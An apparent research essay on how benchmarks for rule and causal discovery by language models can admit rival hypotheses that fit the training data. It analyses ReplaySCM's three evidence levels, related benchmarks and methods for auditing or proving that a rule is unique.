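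Some sets of rules are much harder to teach. Suppose a rule with ten binary inputs gives either 0 on every pattern, or 1 on exactly one pattern and 0 on the rest. To teach "always 0", a teacher must show all 1,024 patterns, because any pattern left out could be the one that gives 1.

### Counterexamples in program synthesis

Programs that write other programs use a similar loop. Solar-Lezama and colleagues devised *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* to complete partly written programs. The synthesizer generates a program that fits the examples so far, and a checker searches for an input on which that program violates the specification. If the checker finds one, the synthesizer adds it to the examples and generates a new program.

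The checker's choice of counterexample can greatly affect how many rivals are eliminated. In the example with nine rules, a synthesizer that proposed "copy C" could receive any of four counterexamples. The pattern 0 1 1 would eliminate six rivals, but 0 0 1 would eliminate only three. For infinite sets of programs, Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesizer that always receives the smallest counterexample can't find any program it couldn't also find with arbitrary ones. Their result doesn't address how quickly the synthesizer finds a correct program.

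This loop needs a checker that can recognize a wrong program. In 2010, Jha and other colleagues presented a method for problems where the specification is incomplete or hard to check, such as working out what deliberately obscured malware does. The synthesizer takes a program that fits the examples and uses a solver to look for another that also fits them but gives a different output on some input, called a *distinguishing input*. The solver can find this separating case without information about which program is right, and the true output then refutes at least one of them.

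The search ends when only one of the programs the synthesizer could write fits the examples. A final check is still worthwhile, because the correct program may not be among those programs.

Jha and Seshia also give the teaching dimension as a lower limit on the number of counterexamples that counterexample-guided synthesis needs for a finite set of programs. The limit holds if examples are the synthesizer's only source of information. If the checker can also certify a correct proposal, a synthesizer that starts by proposing "always 0" can finish without seeing a counterexample if that program is correct. A language model trained on a fixed set of cases gets no such certificate, so the cases alone have to rule out the alternatives.

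### How ReplaySCM's generator removes shortcuts

Batzoglou applies the selection procedure to whole worlds. The problem generator starts with an intended causal system and about eight training worlds. It then lists *shortcuts*, short formulas that fit the training rows for a variable but differ from its intended mechanism. A shortcut has at most five symbols, counting each variable and operator, while the intended mechanisms have three to fourteen.

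The generator produces 170 to 340 candidate worlds and simulates each one with the intended system. A world refutes a shortcut if the shortcut gives a wrong value in any scored row. The generator adds the world that refutes the most shortcuts and repeats the process, up to a limit of 8 to 17 iterations or restarts. A problem is accepted only if its worlds refute a required share of the shortcuts, which Batzoglou sets between 75 and 95 percent for different groups of problems.

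This threshold can leave some shortcuts in place. If a problem began with 200 shortcuts, a 95 percent cut would leave 10 and a 75 percent cut would leave 50. The percentage also depends on the starting list. A list with many obviously fragile formulas is easy to cut by a large percentage, even if the few that remain are the ones a model is most likely to use.

The generator then runs a more targeted search for rival mechanisms that are up to two symbols longer than the intended one and at most eight symbols long, spending up to 2.5 seconds on each variable. When one compact world would refute many of these rivals, the generator adds it. Accepted problems contain up to three such worlds. The generator never adds a world whose intervention matches a held-out one, since that would reveal part of the test.

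A search like this can miss long rival formulas. GPT-5.4's wrong formula for X5 has 15 symbols, while the intended formula has seven. A search that stopped at eight symbols would find the wrong formula only if it had an equivalent within that limit.

Batzoglou compared an initial group of problems with a later group built to rule out rival hypotheses more strictly. When the prompt revealed the causal order, models on average reproduced 69 percent of training worlds and 52 percent of held-out worlds in the initial group, compared with 66 and 57 percent in the later group. The gap therefore fell by about half, as one would expect if fewer wrong rules could fit the training worlds.

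When the prompt hid the order, the gap narrowed only from about 10 points to 9, and the held-out score fell from 46 to 42 percent. But the two groups contain different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of either result.

### Who thinks of the rivals

With enough time, a program can list every formula up to a given length, including rules that no person would think of. But this works only when designers can write the possible rules in a small formal language, and many tests have no such language.

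Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built *ARCANA*, a benchmark of 200 puzzles in which colored grids change according to rules borrowed from familiar things, such as melting ice or rings on a pole. They had to come up with rival rules themselves. When they thought of one that might fit a puzzle's examples, they added or changed examples to refute it. They acknowledge that a single designer cannot be sure of thinking of every alternative.

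In one puzzle about clocks, two rules may still fit all the examples. One rotates the pointer on the right-hand dial by 90 degrees, and the other rotates the hour hand by the same amount. Chen and colleagues chose the hour hand because it is the more natural idea. An example with the hour hand on another dial would have shown which rule was right. Without one, a solver who chooses the other rule contradicts none of the examples, much like the models that failed only on Sun and Saparov's strong accuracy.

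Solvers' answers can also reveal rival hypotheses. An unexpected grid might be a mistake, or it might be the correct output of a rule the designers missed. Chen and colleagues' human participants also wrote a sentence about what each puzzle reminded them of, which could help distinguish the two. If an unexpected grid looks valid, Chen and colleagues say they would revise the puzzle's examples rather than accept two answers. No participant reported an ambiguity after seeing the solutions, but this is fairly weak evidence that there was none, because someone who sees a sensible solution has little reason to defend a different one.

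The most heavily checked version of ReplaySCM uses solvers' answers systematically, adding worlds to refute rivals that language models and search programs had submitted.

### Asking a model for a rival

Evaluators can also ask a model to produce a rival hypothesis. In ReplaySCM's Alternative-SCM task, the prompt includes a causal system that fits the training worlds, and the model must return a different system that also fits them. The model must also give an intervention on one variable and values for the root variables that would make the two systems disagree. A program checks every part of the answer.

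The table compares this task with the ordinary one, in which a model must find a fitting system by itself. Both columns in each pair refer to the same 100 causal systems, and each entry is the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Order revealed: finds a fitting system | Order revealed: gives a rival and separates it | Order hidden: finds a fitting system | Order hidden: gives a rival and separates it |
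|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 96 | 62 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 73 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 92 | 11 | 95 |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 89 | 15 | 87 |

GPT-5.4 did almost as well on problems whose known rivals came from other systems, so it was not just repeating its own earlier answers. However, about 99 percent of its successful rivals changed the mechanism of only one variable. Models that can make a small change to a given system may still miss a rival with a very different structure. Batzoglou also used rivals found in earlier runs, so the success rates do not measure how common rivals are.

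One of Batzoglou's case studies shows how small the change can be. The supplied system has three roots, X3, X4 and X8, and these mechanisms:

- X1 = X3 xor X8
- X2 = X3 xor X8
- X6 = X1 xor X2
- X7 = X1 xor X2
- X5 = 1 when X4 has the same truth value as "(X1 and X6) xor (X2 or X4)"

GPT-5.4's rival hypothesis changes only the mechanism for X6, to X6 = X7. In the original system, X6 and X7 are both X1 xor X2, so they are equal unless an intervention sets one of them. The rival fitted every training world, so no scored row for X6 had X7 set to a value other than X1 xor X2.

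To separate the systems, GPT-5.4 proposed setting X7 to 1, with X3 = 1, X4 = 1 and X8 = 0. The results are:

| System | X1 | X2 | X7 (set) | X6 | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4's rival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any row from the intervention that sets only X7 would be a counterexample to the rival, whatever the root values. X1 and X2 have the same formula, so under this intervention the supplied system always gives X6 = 0 and the rival always gives X6 = 1.

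GPT-5.4 had failed the ordinary version of this problem with the causal order hidden, giving an answer that reproduced 44 percent of the training worlds and 25 percent of the held-out ones. That answer also contained X6 = X7, along with other wrong mechanisms. Finding a fitting system requires getting every mechanism right at once, while making a rival requires only one change that doesn't show up in the training worlds.

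### Whether models look for tests that could refute them

Alternative-SCM instructs the model to find a disagreement. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested whether models look for refuting cases while trying to discover a rule. It adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them ask about other triples. People tended to guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and to test it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fit both the guess and the real rule, which was any increasing sequence. A triple such as 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished the two, because it fits only the real rule.

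In the new version, the items are words and the rules are categories. A model might see three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". On each turn, it states a hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a separate instance of the same model tells it whether they fit the rule. The game lasts up to 20 turns.

Which tests can refute a hypothesis depends on how it relates to the rule. If the rule is "animals", the hypothesis "vertebrates" is too narrow. Every triple of vertebrates will conform to the rule, so the model has to try a triple outside its hypothesis. Three insects would refute the hypothesis because they conform to the rule, but three hammers would not, because they fall outside both categories. The hypothesis "living things" is too broad, so the model would need a triple inside it that breaks the rule, such as three plants. When a hypothesis only partly overlaps with the rule,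 triples inside or outside the hypothesis can refute it.

Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 percent of its games. Among models without extended reasoning, the best found it in 41 percent. Those models used roughly 66 to 82 percent of their tests on items that fitted their current hypothesis, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.2-Chat.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then used GPT-5-Mini to classify how each hypothesis related to the rule, which let them estimate how often a test refuted the model's current hypothesis. The rate was 18 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, about 50 percent for GPT-5.2-Chat and 59 percent for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

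Across the twelve models, those that more often tested items outside their hypotheses also tended to win more often (rank correlation 0.78). The games favor this habit because the opening items come from a narrow category and so suggest a narrow rule. If they had suggested rules that were too broad, testing items inside the hypothesis would have worked better. Wrong replies from the second instance do not seem to explain the differences between models, since Bertolazzi and colleagues found that such errors had no clear effect on success. The models are a generation behind the best ones of late 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

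In ReplaySCM's ordinary tasks, the evaluator chooses all the interventions. A model can therefore do well when the training worlds contain the right counterexamples, even if it would not have searched for them itself.

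## One experiment: the same causal systems at three levels of evidence

Batzoglou measured how much the choice of worlds matters by giving nine language models the same 100 causal systems at three levels of evidence. Each level adds training worlds to the one before, while the eight held-out worlds stay the same. Every problem comes in two versions, one that gives the causal order of the variables and one that omits it but still identifies the root variables.

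One of the benchmark's main results is that most models do worse when they don't know the order. This may simply be because the order is hard to work out. But hiding the order also allows more answers, so more systems may fit the same worlds, and a model could fail on held-out worlds because it picked the wrong one. The experiment tests this second explanation. If it fully explained the gap between the two versions, the gap should close as new evidence rules out the wrong systems.

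GPT-5.4's answers to one problem show how knowing the causal order can help. The true order was X8, X7, X3, X5, X2, X1, X6, X4. GPT-5.4 reproduced every world when the prompt included this order. Without it, GPT-5.4 computed X2 from X1 instead of from the root X3, and its answer reproduced only five of the nine training worlds. X1 resembles X3 in many rows, but the order alone rules out X1 as a cause of X2, because X1 comes later.

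### How the levels differ

The *Original* level uses the problems as the generator accepted them, after its own search for shortcuts.

For *Extra Worlds*, Batzoglou added three or four training worlds to each problem, 3.09 on average. A program searched observational worlds and worlds with an intervention on a single variable for those that supplied the most missing local patterns, without targeting any particular rival. Both versions of a problem received the same additions.

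*Counterexample Audit* starts from Extra Worlds and adds more:

1. Worlds that supply the remaining local patterns, until coverage is complete.
2. A separating world for each rival that a language model or search program submitted at the Extra Worlds level, if the rival still fits.
3. Separating worlds for any rivals that turn up when another search program runs with 50 different random seeds on each problem.

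The finished problems average 14.27 training worlds. Some have only 11, the minimum at the Extra Worlds level, so they needed no additions.

| | Original | Extra Worlds | Counterexample Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training worlds per problem | 8 to 11 | 11 to 14 | 11 to 23 |
| Mean support coverage | 0.8949 | 0.9815 | 1.0 |
| Problems with full coverage | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Problems with a discovered rival, order revealed | 76 | 34 | 0 |
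| Problems with a discovered rival, order hidden | 72 | 34 | 0 |

A problem has a discovered rival if any of the nine language models or two search programs submitted a wrong system that reproduced every training world. At the Original level, about three quarters of the problems had one, even after the generator's filtering.

The step from Original to Extra Worlds tests the effect of coverage alone. The average share of missing patterns fell from 10.5 percent to under 2 percent, and the number of problems with a discovered rival fell by more than half, although nobody had chosen the new worlds to refute those rivals. The last step completes the coverage and also adds counterexamples. Batzoglou doesn't report how many of the remaining rivals the completed coverage ruled out and how many needed their own counterexample.

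These counts include only the rivals that someone found, and the 72 must be too low. A system that respects the revealed order is also a legal answer when the prompt hides the order, and at the Original level both versions have the same training worlds. So at least 76 of the hidden-order problems must have a rival.

### What the additions exposed in GPT-5.4's answers

At the Original level, GPT-5.4 fitted every training world in 58 problems when the order was revealed and in 62 when it was hidden, so hiding the order did not lower this score.

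But 27 of the 58 fitting answers with the order revealed were rivals, as were 36 of the 62 with it hidden. Removing them leaves 31 and 26 problems, so the hidden-order version no longer looks easier. The table gives the same breakdown at each level. An answer counts as the intended system if each of its mechanisms gives the intended output for every possible input.

| GPT-5.4's answers | Revealed: Original | Revealed: Extra Worlds | Revealed: Audit | Hidden: Original | Hidden: Extra Worlds | Hidden: Audit |
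|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted every training world | 58 | 63 | 53 | 62 | 43 | 43 |
| Of these, rivals | 27 | 13 | 0 | 36 | 17 | 0 |
| Of these, the intended system | 31 | 50 | 53 | 26 | 26 | 43 |
| Of these, passed every held-out world | 40 | 53 | 53 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| Share of fitting answers that passed every held-out world | 0.690 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.767 | 1.000 |

Each column covers 100 problems except the last, which covers 99, so the final 43 is 43.4 percent.

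Some rivals passed the held-out test. The intended system reproduces any world, so all 31 intended answers in the first column passed, and the other nine answers that passed in that column must have been rivals. Across the four columns that contain rivals, 24 of the 93 rivals passed all eight held-out worlds, so an evaluator who relied on those worlds alone would have accepted about a quarter of the wrong systems that fitted the training data.

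At the last level, every fitting answer is the intended system, so all of them must pass. The perfect pass rates there are therefore not separate evidence.

The nine models together gave 328 fitting answers at the last level, and every one was the intended system. As Batzoglou describes the procedure, the counterexamples from language models' answers targeted answers given at the Extra Worlds level. The models then answered the enlarged problems afresh, so they could have found new rivals.

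With the order revealed, the extra evidence also helped GPT-5.4 find the intended system, which it did in 50 problems at the Extra Worlds level, up from 31. With the order hidden, the same added worlds reduced the number of fitting answers and the number of rivals by 19 each, but the number of intended systems stayed at 26 and rose only at the last level, to 43. The added worlds did raise the share of individual mechanisms it got right in the hidden-order version, from 71 to 77 percent.

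GPT-5.4 had fewer rivals at Extra Worlds than at Original even among the problems it fitted at both levels, so the change was not just due to it solving different problems at each level. With the order revealed, it fitted 44 problems at both levels, and its rivals among them fell from 18 to 7. With the order hidden, it fitted 33 at both levels, and its rivals among them fell only from 14 to 11.

The figures of 31 and 26 reflect a model's bias as well as its ability, because bias partly decides whether the model picks the intended system or a rival that fits the evidence equally well. The subtraction doesn't account for whether the model would have found the right answer with more evidence.

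The size of the gap is also uncertain. With the order revealed, GPT-5.4 found 5 more intended systems at Original, 24 more at Extra Worlds, and about 10 more per hundred at the last level. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives each gap a margin of error of about 13 points, so the first and last gaps could be due to chance. Comparing the answers problem by problem might give narrower margins.

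### The other eight models

The next table shows how many of each model's answers fit and, in brackets, how many of those were the intended system. At the last level the two numbers are always equal.

| Model | Revealed: Original | Revealed: Extra Worlds | Revealed: Audit | Hidden: Original | Hidden: Extra Worlds | Hidden: Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (31) | 63 (50) | 53 | 62 (26) | 43 (26) | 43 |
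| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 (27) | 38 (30) | 46 | 28 (13) | 27 (20) | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 (29) | 30 (29) | 30 | 11 (11) | 18 (16) | 21 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 (16) | 23 (20) | 23 | 17 (11) | 13 (10) | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 (15) | 14 (8) | 21 | 21 (9) | 17 (12) | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 31 (11) | 12 (11) | 10 | 15 (6) | 9 (8) | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 (5) | 2 (2) | 2 | 7 (2) | 5 (5) | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 |
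| DeepSeek Reasoner | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 |
| All nine | 254 (135) | 186 (154) | 191 | 161 (78) | 132 (97) | 137 |

Nearly half of the fitting answers at the Original level were rivals. As evidence increased, the models fitted fewer problems but found the intended system more often, so the number of fitting answers is a misleading way to compare the levels. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 fitted 20 fewer revealed-order problems after receiving the extra worlds, but the number of intended systems it found rose from 27 to 30, and then to 46 at the last level.

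On problems with the order revealed, Grok 4's fitting answers fell from 31 to 10, but its answers that gave the intended system only fell from 11 to 10, so almost all the answers it lost were rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave few rivals even at the Original level, where they made up 8 of its 37 fitting answers with the order revealed and none of its 11 with the order hidden. Its bias may happen to suit the way the generator builds mechanisms.

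Together, the nine models produced 57 more intended systems in the revealed-order version than in the hidden-order version at both Original and Extra Worlds, and 54 more at the last level. Ambiguity therefore does not seem to explain most of the difference. It may explain some, since the hidden-order total rose from 58 percent of the revealed-order total to 72 percent.

Hiding the order did not make the problems harder for every model. Grok 4.3 fitted two problems with the order revealed at each of the last two levels, compared with five and then six with it hidden. At the last level, it also reproduced slightly more of the held-out worlds with the order hidden, 16.5 percent against 13.3. With so few complete solutions, this could easily be chance. With the order hidden, Grok 4.3 was still worse at working out which variables affect which. At the Extra Worlds level, its proposed links scored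 0.714 with the order revealed and 0.541 with it hidden, where 1 means exactly the right links.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a partial exception. At the Extra Worlds level, it found 8 intended systems with the order revealed and 12 with it hidden, but it reproduced more held-out worlds with the order revealed (46.5 percent compared with 34.3 percent). At the last level, it did better on both measures with the order revealed. Kimi K2 Thinking fitted no problems in either version at the last level, so its result there has little bearing on the question.

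### Longer prompts and a stricter test

Adding worlds also makes the test stricter, independently of ambiguity. An exact fit can require reproducing 23 worlds at the last level, compared with at most 11 at the first. The added worlds are meant to give wrong systems more chances to fail, and the intended system still reproduces every world. A stricter test can therefore explain a fall in the number of answers that fit, but not a change in the number of intended systems.

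The held-out score avoids this problem because it uses the same eight worlds at every level and counts all answers, whether or not they fit the training worlds. With the order revealed, GPT-5.4 reproduced 75 percent of held-out worlds at Original, 88 percent at Extra Worlds and 85 percent at the last level. With the order hidden, it reproduced 72, 78 and 80 percent.

Batzoglou gives 95 percent intervals for the change from Original to Extra Worlds. Four of the eighteen changes were clear improvements:

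| Model and version | Change in share of held-out worlds reproduced, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, order revealed | +13.3 | +7.7 to +18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, order hidden | +16.5 | +8.9 to +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order hidden | +12.4 | +6.4 to +18.5 |
| Grok 4.20, order hidden | +11.6 | +3.6 to +19.6 |

None of the others was clearly a rise or a fall.

Prompt length is harder to separate from evidence. Each row of a ten-variable problem lists ten values, so three new worlds of eleven rows each add 330 values, probably one or two thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Other experiments suggest that this much extra text could affect a model even with no useful information in it.

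In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. All five models they tested got fewer problems right. Accuracy fell from 73.8 to 64 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and from 74.8 to 70.8 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of Batzoglou's nine models. For the two models they examined more closely, most of the loss was on medium and hard problems.

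The models also reasoned for less time, largely because they did less after reaching a first answer. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again. It stopped reasoning within that stretch 21 percent of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text and 46 percent when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. This could matter a great deal in ReplaySCM, where a model that skips a final check may miss the one row its formula gets wrong.

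*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether models fail on long inputs because they lose track of the relevant facts. Du, Tian and colleagues inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 percent.

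The effect varied. A Gemini model scored 6 to 9 points higher on school mathematics when Du and colleagues inserted only blank space. These are older models, but the variation is a reason not to correct Batzoglou's scores by assuming that each added world lowers them by a fixed amount.

Irrelevant text is an imperfect comparison, because ReplaySCM's added worlds contain evidence needed for the task. *FindStatBench* (2026) is a closer one. In it, models use a description and a few examples to write programs that compute properties of mathematical objects. For some well-known constructions, models could score perfectly from the description alone, but adding five correct worked examples could reduce the score to almost zero. The paper's explanation is that the examples draw the model away from the standard program it would otherwise have written. All eleven models also did much worse on long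 prompts. ReplaySCM has no familiar program to recall, so examples are less likely to mislead models in that way.

A control group would help separate the effect of longer prompts from the effect of new evidence. An evaluator could repeat some of the training worlds in the Original problems until the prompts were as long as those at the Extra Worlds level. ReplaySCM has no noise, so the repeated worlds would rule out no additional hypotheses. If a model's score still fell, the extra length would be the likely cause. The difference in scores between the repeated-worlds version and the Extra Worlds version would then be a better estimate of the new evidence's effect.

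One of Batzoglou's search programs provides a partial check, because it reads the worlds as data rather than as a prompt. It uses the statistics package bnlearn to propose which variables affect which, then searches for formulas that fit exactly. With the order revealed, it fitted all 100 problems at both Original and Extra Worlds, and the number of rivals among its answers fell from 38 to 18. With the order hidden, it fitted 100 problems at Original and 99 at Extra Worlds, and the number of rivals fell from 45 to 24. Prompt length and the loss of one solved problem can't explain these drops, so the added worlds must have refuted many of the rivals the program would otherwise have returned.

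Length also matters little when comparing the two versions of a problem at the same level. At Original and Extra Worlds, both versions contain the same worlds, and their prompts differ mainly in whether they state the order. At Extra Worlds, all nine models reproduced fewer held-out worlds with the order hidden, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero for all but Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference was 10 points for GPT-5.4, with an interval from 4.3 to 15.5, and 20 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the last level, the two versions may contain different counterexamples, so comparing them isolates the effect of hiding the order less well.

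Batzoglou stored one answer per model for each version of a problem, so some of the smaller changes between levels, such as GPT-5.4's fall from 63 fitting answers to 53, could partly reflect chance variation between runs.

### How far the scores apply to newer models

Batzoglou's list of run dates, which omits Grok 4.3, spans February 8 to April 26, 2026. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 to March 5. The models had no tools, and GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort. A model that could run code might write a search program and fit many more problems.

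The ReplaySCM results are useful for comparing levels of evidence, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers newer versions of two of the models in this experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The ambiguity at the Original level would remain even with a more capable model. At that level, the bnlearn-based program fitted every revealed-order problem but still returned 38 rivals.

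## What remains uncertain when no rival has been found

At the last of ReplaySCM's three levels, every rival that anyone had found fails in at least one training world. Batzoglou states that this does not prove the intended systems unique. An evaluator in this position could make three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
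| A search found no rival | A search with known limits | Any rival the search missed |
| No rival exists within a stated class | A check that covers every member of the class | Rivals outside the class |
| The rule is unique | A check or proof that covers every possible hypothesis | Nothing, if the evidence contains no errors |

An *audit* is a search, within fixed limits, for rival hypotheses that still fit the training cases. ReplaySCM's audit supports only the claim that its search found no rival.

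### What the audit could find

The audit looked for rivals in the answers that the language models and a symbolic search program gave at the Extra Worlds level, and in the bnlearn-based program's 50 runs on each version of a problem. The symbolic program looks directly for formulas that fit every training row, but only those with at most 12 symbols, and some intended mechanisms have 14.

The symbolic program also submits the first system it finds that fits all the training worlds. If that is the intended system, the program stops without looking for another, so its success on a problem is weak evidence that no rival exists. The bnlearn-based program allows formulas of up to 13 symbols and also returns only one system per run.

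A search for rival formulas up to a given length may not examine all of them. After generating the problems, Batzoglou checked for rivals up to four symbols longer than the intended formula, with a maximum of ten, but the check was also limited to four seconds per variable and 80,000 search states per formula size. Where it reached either limit, it had not examined every formula in that range, so it could rule out such rivals only for variables on which it finished.

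### Rivals that must exist

Counting shows that rival hypotheses remain for the largest problems. In a ten-variable system, the last variable has nine predecessors, which can form 512 patterns. The finished problems have at most 23 training worlds of 12 rows each, or 276 rows, so at least 236 patterns never occur in training. A rival can match the intended mechanism on every pattern except one of these, where it gives the opposite output. This rival fits every training row but would fail if an experimenter set all nine predecessors to that pattern.

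Nobody is likely to submit such a rule, because it depends on all nine predecessors, so it usually needs a long formula, and nothing in the training worlds suggests it. But its existence makes the claim of uniqueness false for these problems, no matter how many searches fail to find a rival.

In the smallest problems, the same kind of count could prove uniqueness. A six-variable system has three computed variables, with three, four and five predecessors, so their mechanisms have 8, 16 and 32 possible input patterns. If the prompt reveals the order and all of these patterns occur in scored rows, no other system fits. Batzoglou's coverage figure does not establish whether they all occur, because it mostly counts patterns of three variables.

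### Checking every rule with up to four inputs

An evaluator who cannot prove uniqueness may still be able to prove that no rival exists in a useful class. Suppose the class contains every rule that uses at most four earlier variables, however long its formula. ReplaySCM records every variable, so a system fits the training worlds exactly when each of its mechanisms fits its own scored rows. The evaluator can therefore check one variable at a time:

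1. List every set of four predecessors. Nine predecessors give 126 sets.
2. For each set, compare the scored rows that have the same pattern of those four variables. If two such rows have different outputs, no rule that uses only those variables can fit.
3. If no rows conflict and the set lacks one of the mechanism's real inputs, a rival exists.
4. If the set contains all the real inputs, a rival exists only if one of the 16 patterns is missing.

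Rules with fewer than four inputs need no separate check, because each of them is also a rule over some set of four.

This procedure covers long formulas as well as short ones. It would have revealed the gap behind GPT-5.4's 15-symbol formula for X5, because at least three of that mechanism's 16 input patterns never occurred. It is also exact, whereas complete coverage of $2k$ variables is enough to rule out rivals but not always necessary. The procedure takes more work when the prompt hides the order of the variables, because the evaluator must also consider later variables as inputs and discard combinations that form a loop.

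### What fifty empty searches show

If an exact check is impractical, an evaluator can still ask how likely a search was to find a rival. Suppose one run of the bnlearn-based program has a chance $p$ of returning a rival on a particular problem. If the runs are independent, all 50 miss with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. This probability is 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

So 50 empty runs give an upper limit of about 5.8 percent on the program's chance of success per run, with 95 percent confidence. Smaller chances could easily escape notice:

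| Chance of finding a rival in one run | Chance that 50 runs all miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 5.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 empty runs.

The limit applies to the program's chance of returning a rival, not to whether one exists. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that if a language model has zero probability of producing a valid hypothesis, no number of samples will reveal it. The bnlearn-based program cannot return a rule that needs more than 13 symbols, whatever its random seed. A second program that searches differently may therefore add more to an audit than another 50 seeds.

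The calculation also assumes that 50 runs on the finished problem found no rival. When a run found a rival, Batzoglou added a world to refute it. The description of this procedure does not mention rerunning all the seeds afterwards, but the results for the finished problems include a 50-seed check that found no rivals, which suggests a rerun. If Batzoglou repeated the runs until a set of 50 found no rival, the limit would be less secure, because even with a 3 percent chance of finding a rival on each run, each set would have a 22 percent chance of finding none.

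### The models' answers to the finished problems

The language models gave 328 fitting answers to the finished problems, and none was a rival. At the Extra Worlds level, about a fifth of their fitting answers had been rivals.

The later answers should be new evidence, because the audit used the earlier ones. However, Batzoglou also describes adding worlds until no rival from the models' outputs still fits, and does not say whether those outputs include answers to the finished problems. If they do, the procedure guarantees a count of zero.

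If the answers are new, they are good evidence that models rarely fit the finished problems with a rival. If all 328 fitting answers were independent, the upper limit on how often a fitting answer is a rival would be 0.9 percent. That is probably too optimistic, because nine models answered the same 100 problems and some of those problems may be easier for all of them. A more cautious calculation uses only GPT-5.4's 53 fitting answers with the order revealed, each from a different problem, and gives a limit of 5.5 percent. Neither figure applies to problems that no model solved, which could still have a rival that no model came close to finding.

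### Listing every valid hypothesis

HypoSpace avoids this uncertainty by using problems small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. In one task, a model sees a top view of stacked blocks and proposes structures that match it. If three squares are filled and each stack can be one to three blocks high, $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ structures match.

In another task, the model must give causal graphs after learning which variables change when an experimenter disturbs a particular variable. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes neither A nor B. The graph must have a link from A to B, since C doesn't affect B and so cannot carry A's influence to it. It must also have a link from B to C. Exactly two graphs fit, because A may or may not also affect C directly. Disturbing single variables cannot distinguish these graphs, but disturbing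 A while holding B fixed would.

A complete list also reveals how much a language model's own search misses. Chen, Lin and colleagues asked each model for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. On larger versions of the two tasks, every proposal from three models was valid, but the models often repeated themselves and left many hypotheses out:

| Model | Share of 160 valid graphs found | Share of 125 valid structures found |
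|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

An auditor relying on one of these models would have received only valid hypotheses and could easily have thought the list was complete. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may find more.

In a third task, models write formulas with two binary inputs. In one problem with a single observation, 40 formulas were valid. GPT-4o found nine of them and stopped, saying it had covered all the possibilities. But HypoSpace counts many formulas as different even when they always give the same output. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so one observation leaves eight hypotheses under the definition used here. GPT-4o's nine formulas could in principle have included all eight. The results for graphs and block structures are therefore better evidence that models miss real rivals.

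The formula task is still useful for comparing ways of searching. Tripling the number of proposals on its hardest version changed the share of formulas found, which fell 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose 1.8 for Claude Opus 4. Chen, Lin and colleagues also asked for formulas with a specified number of operators. Grok 4, which had found none of the valid formulas with more than three operators, then found 17 percent of them. The same instruction made DeepSeek-R1 much worse overall, so it doesn't help every model, but it did lead to formulas that ordinary sampling had missed.

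Listing every hypothesis that fits the data can work with real data too, if the problem is small. Chen, Lin and colleagues used results for six yeast genes, which recorded whether cells survived after losing one gene or two. They listed every Boolean rule in their hypothesis language that fitted the results. The list shrank as they added results for pairs of genes, and the pair that eliminated the most rules was one whose joint loss was lethal. Such a result is a good counterexample, and researchers can use the full list to count exactly how many rivals it refutes.

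### Machines with a limited number of states

A proof does not always require a list. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), Tsun Chow showed how a finite set of tests can prove that a machine behaves correctly on input sequences of any length. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state, so the same input can have different effects at different times.

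Suppose a machine has one button and a lamp that should never light. A tester presses the button ten times, and the lamp stays off. If the machine has at most ten states, this proves that the lamp will never light. Either the ten presses started from ten different states, which is all of them, or the machine returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating that cycle. But a machine with eleven states could light the lamp on the eleventh press.

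Chow's method extends this reasoning to machines with many inputs and an intended design of any finite size. The tester knows the intended machine and assumes an upper limit on the number of states in the real one. The tests visit every intended state and use every intended transition. They continue with every input sequence up to the length needed to expose any extra states, and end with sequences that distinguish the intended states. A machine within the limit that passes all these tests behaves exactly like the intended one.

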